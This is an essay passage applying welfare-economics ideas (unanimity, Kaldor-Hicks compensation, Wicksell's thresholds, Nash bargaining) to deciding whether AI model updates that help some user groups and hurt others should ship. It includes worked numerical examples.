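When there are many groups, combining updates can greatly affect the chance that no group's score falls. Suppose there are 20 groups, and each update changes each group's score by an average of +1 point, with a standard deviation of 2 points. If all these changes are independent and normally distributed, the chance that no group's score falls depends on how many updates the developer releases at once.

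| Updates released together | Chance that a given group gains | Chance that all 20 gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 0.06% |
| 4 | 84% | 3% |
| 16 | 98% | 63% |
| 25 | 99.4% | 88% |

A unanimity rule applied to each update separately would block nearly all progress here, even though every group would gain from accepting all the updates. This is a version of Buchanan and Tullock's argument for judging a rule over a long series of decisions. The argument holds only if every group gains on average. If a group loses a point from a typical update, combining more updates makes its loss more certain.

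Nor do effects always add. If d₁ and d₂ are two changes to the weights, the effect of making both on loss i is approximately the sum of their separate effects plus

d₁ᵀHᵢd₂,

where Hᵢ is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. This extra term can be large. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, training on mathematics raised the base model's science score, but it cut the score by 12.9 points in a model that had already trained on science.

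In *To Mix or To Merge*, two of the five specialist models lost a little on at least one of the nine benchmarks, but every merged model improved on all nine.

Users have to wait longer for the improvements in a combined release, and the release can hide a harmful part. If a developer adds a change of (−1, −1) to the combination above, both groups still gain a point and have no reason to object, although they would have gained two without it. The developer could find the harmful part by testing the release with each part removed in turn, but this would take many more tests.

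### Paying those who lose

Hicks realized that a strict rule against losses would block almost every economic reform, because any change in prices helps one side of the market and hurts the other. Earlier in 1939, the economist Nicholas Kaldor had suggested counting a reform as an improvement if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still come out ahead.

The Kaldor-Hicks test requires only that the winners could compensate the losers, not that they do. *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law, explains that Kaldor considered it a political question whether the losers should actually receive compensation. His example was Britain's repeal of its tariffs on grain in 1846, which made bread cheaper but harmed landowners. Without compensation, the losers are still worse off, so the reform is not a Pareto improvement. Hicks didn't think that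 losers should always be compensated, but he complained that progress without compensation had "accumulated a roll of victims".

The test can also give contradictory results. The economist Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941 that a move from one situation to another and the move back can both pass.

Actually paying the losers avoids the first problem. Suppose an update gives two points to 90% of users and takes ten points from the other 10%, and every user values a point at 10 cents a month. For every ten users, the nine winners together gain $1.80 a month and the loser loses $1.00. If the developer raises each winner's monthly price by 12 cents and gives the loser a $1.08 discount, all ten are 8 cents a month better off.

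To compensate the losers, the developer has to know who lost and how much, and users have a reason to exaggerate. A discount also can't compensate people who pay nothing, including people who have never used the model but may be harmed if an update weakens its safeguards. Hicks adds that the side effects of paying compensation should also be counted, and that they may be large enough to make a small reform not worthwhile.

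### Giving people different models

Users don't need a veto over an update they can decline. A developer can keep the old model available, or train a separate adapter (a small set of added weights, such as a LoRA) for users the update would make worse off. Buchanan and Tullock make a similar point about governments. If people can move, the cost of moving limits both the harm they can suffer and the time worth spending on arguing with their neighbors.

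O'Hare's main method gives each party its own edits to the shared network. The edits can't affect decisions about any other party's items, and each party can undo its own exactly. In the tests, none of these edits changed another party's decisions, whereas the shared training methods usually did.

Keeping the parties separate lowers accuracy when they have something in common. When the same correction applied to all three parties, each still had to learn it from its own records, without the other two-thirds of the evidence. In that case, O'Hare's method was 1.2 points less accurate than a large network trained on everyone's records, and 2.4 points less accurate than another pooled method, boosted decision trees.

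Keeping old models available also costs money, because the developer has to run and maintain every version. It can be dangerous too. For example, if an update is meant to stop a model from helping with cyberattacks, attackers could keep using the old version.

### Replacing the unanimity rule

Wicksell worried that a minority might abuse its veto. According to *Wicksell, Knut (1851-1926)*, he later settled for the approval of three-quarters or seven-eighths of the voters, because requiring unanimity would make agreement too hard to reach.

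A lower threshold also makes a rule less sensitive to noise. In the earlier example, an update raised accuracy from 80% to 82% in all 20 groups, but with 500 test items per group for each model, the chance of measuring a gain in every group was only 0.9%. The chance of measuring a gain in at least 18 groups, enough to meet a seven-eighths threshold, is about 18%. For at least 15 groups, or three-quarters, it is about 77%. But the three-quarters rule allows real losses in five groups, and they could be the same five with every update.

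A *worst-group rule* accepts an update if it raises the lowest score. In the quarter-circle example, it would lead to about (60, 60) from any starting point, so group A would lose 15 points if the model started at (75, 40). The rule would even accept an update that took ten points from each of 19 groups and gave the worst-off group a tenth of a point, as long as that group remained the lowest. It also requires scores to be comparable across groups, but a 60 in translation isn't necessarily worse than a 70 in programming.

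The mathematician John Nash proposed a bargaining rule in 1950 that doesn't need such comparisons. It picks the outcome that maximizes the product of everyone's gains over a fallback, and considers only outcomes where nobody falls below it. If the fallback is the model at (30, 30), the rule maximizes

(A − 30)(B − 30),

where A and B are the two groups' scores. The result is again about (60, 60). Doubling all of one group's scores, including its fallback, would double the product for every outcome and leave the choice unchanged.

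Nash's rule helps a developer choose among Pareto improvements, but it can't create more of them. It picks about (69, 49) with model P as the fallback, and allows no change when the fallback is the model at (75, 40). If the developer kept the original model at (30, 30) as the fallback, the result would return to (60, 60), but group A would lose 15 points compared with its current model.
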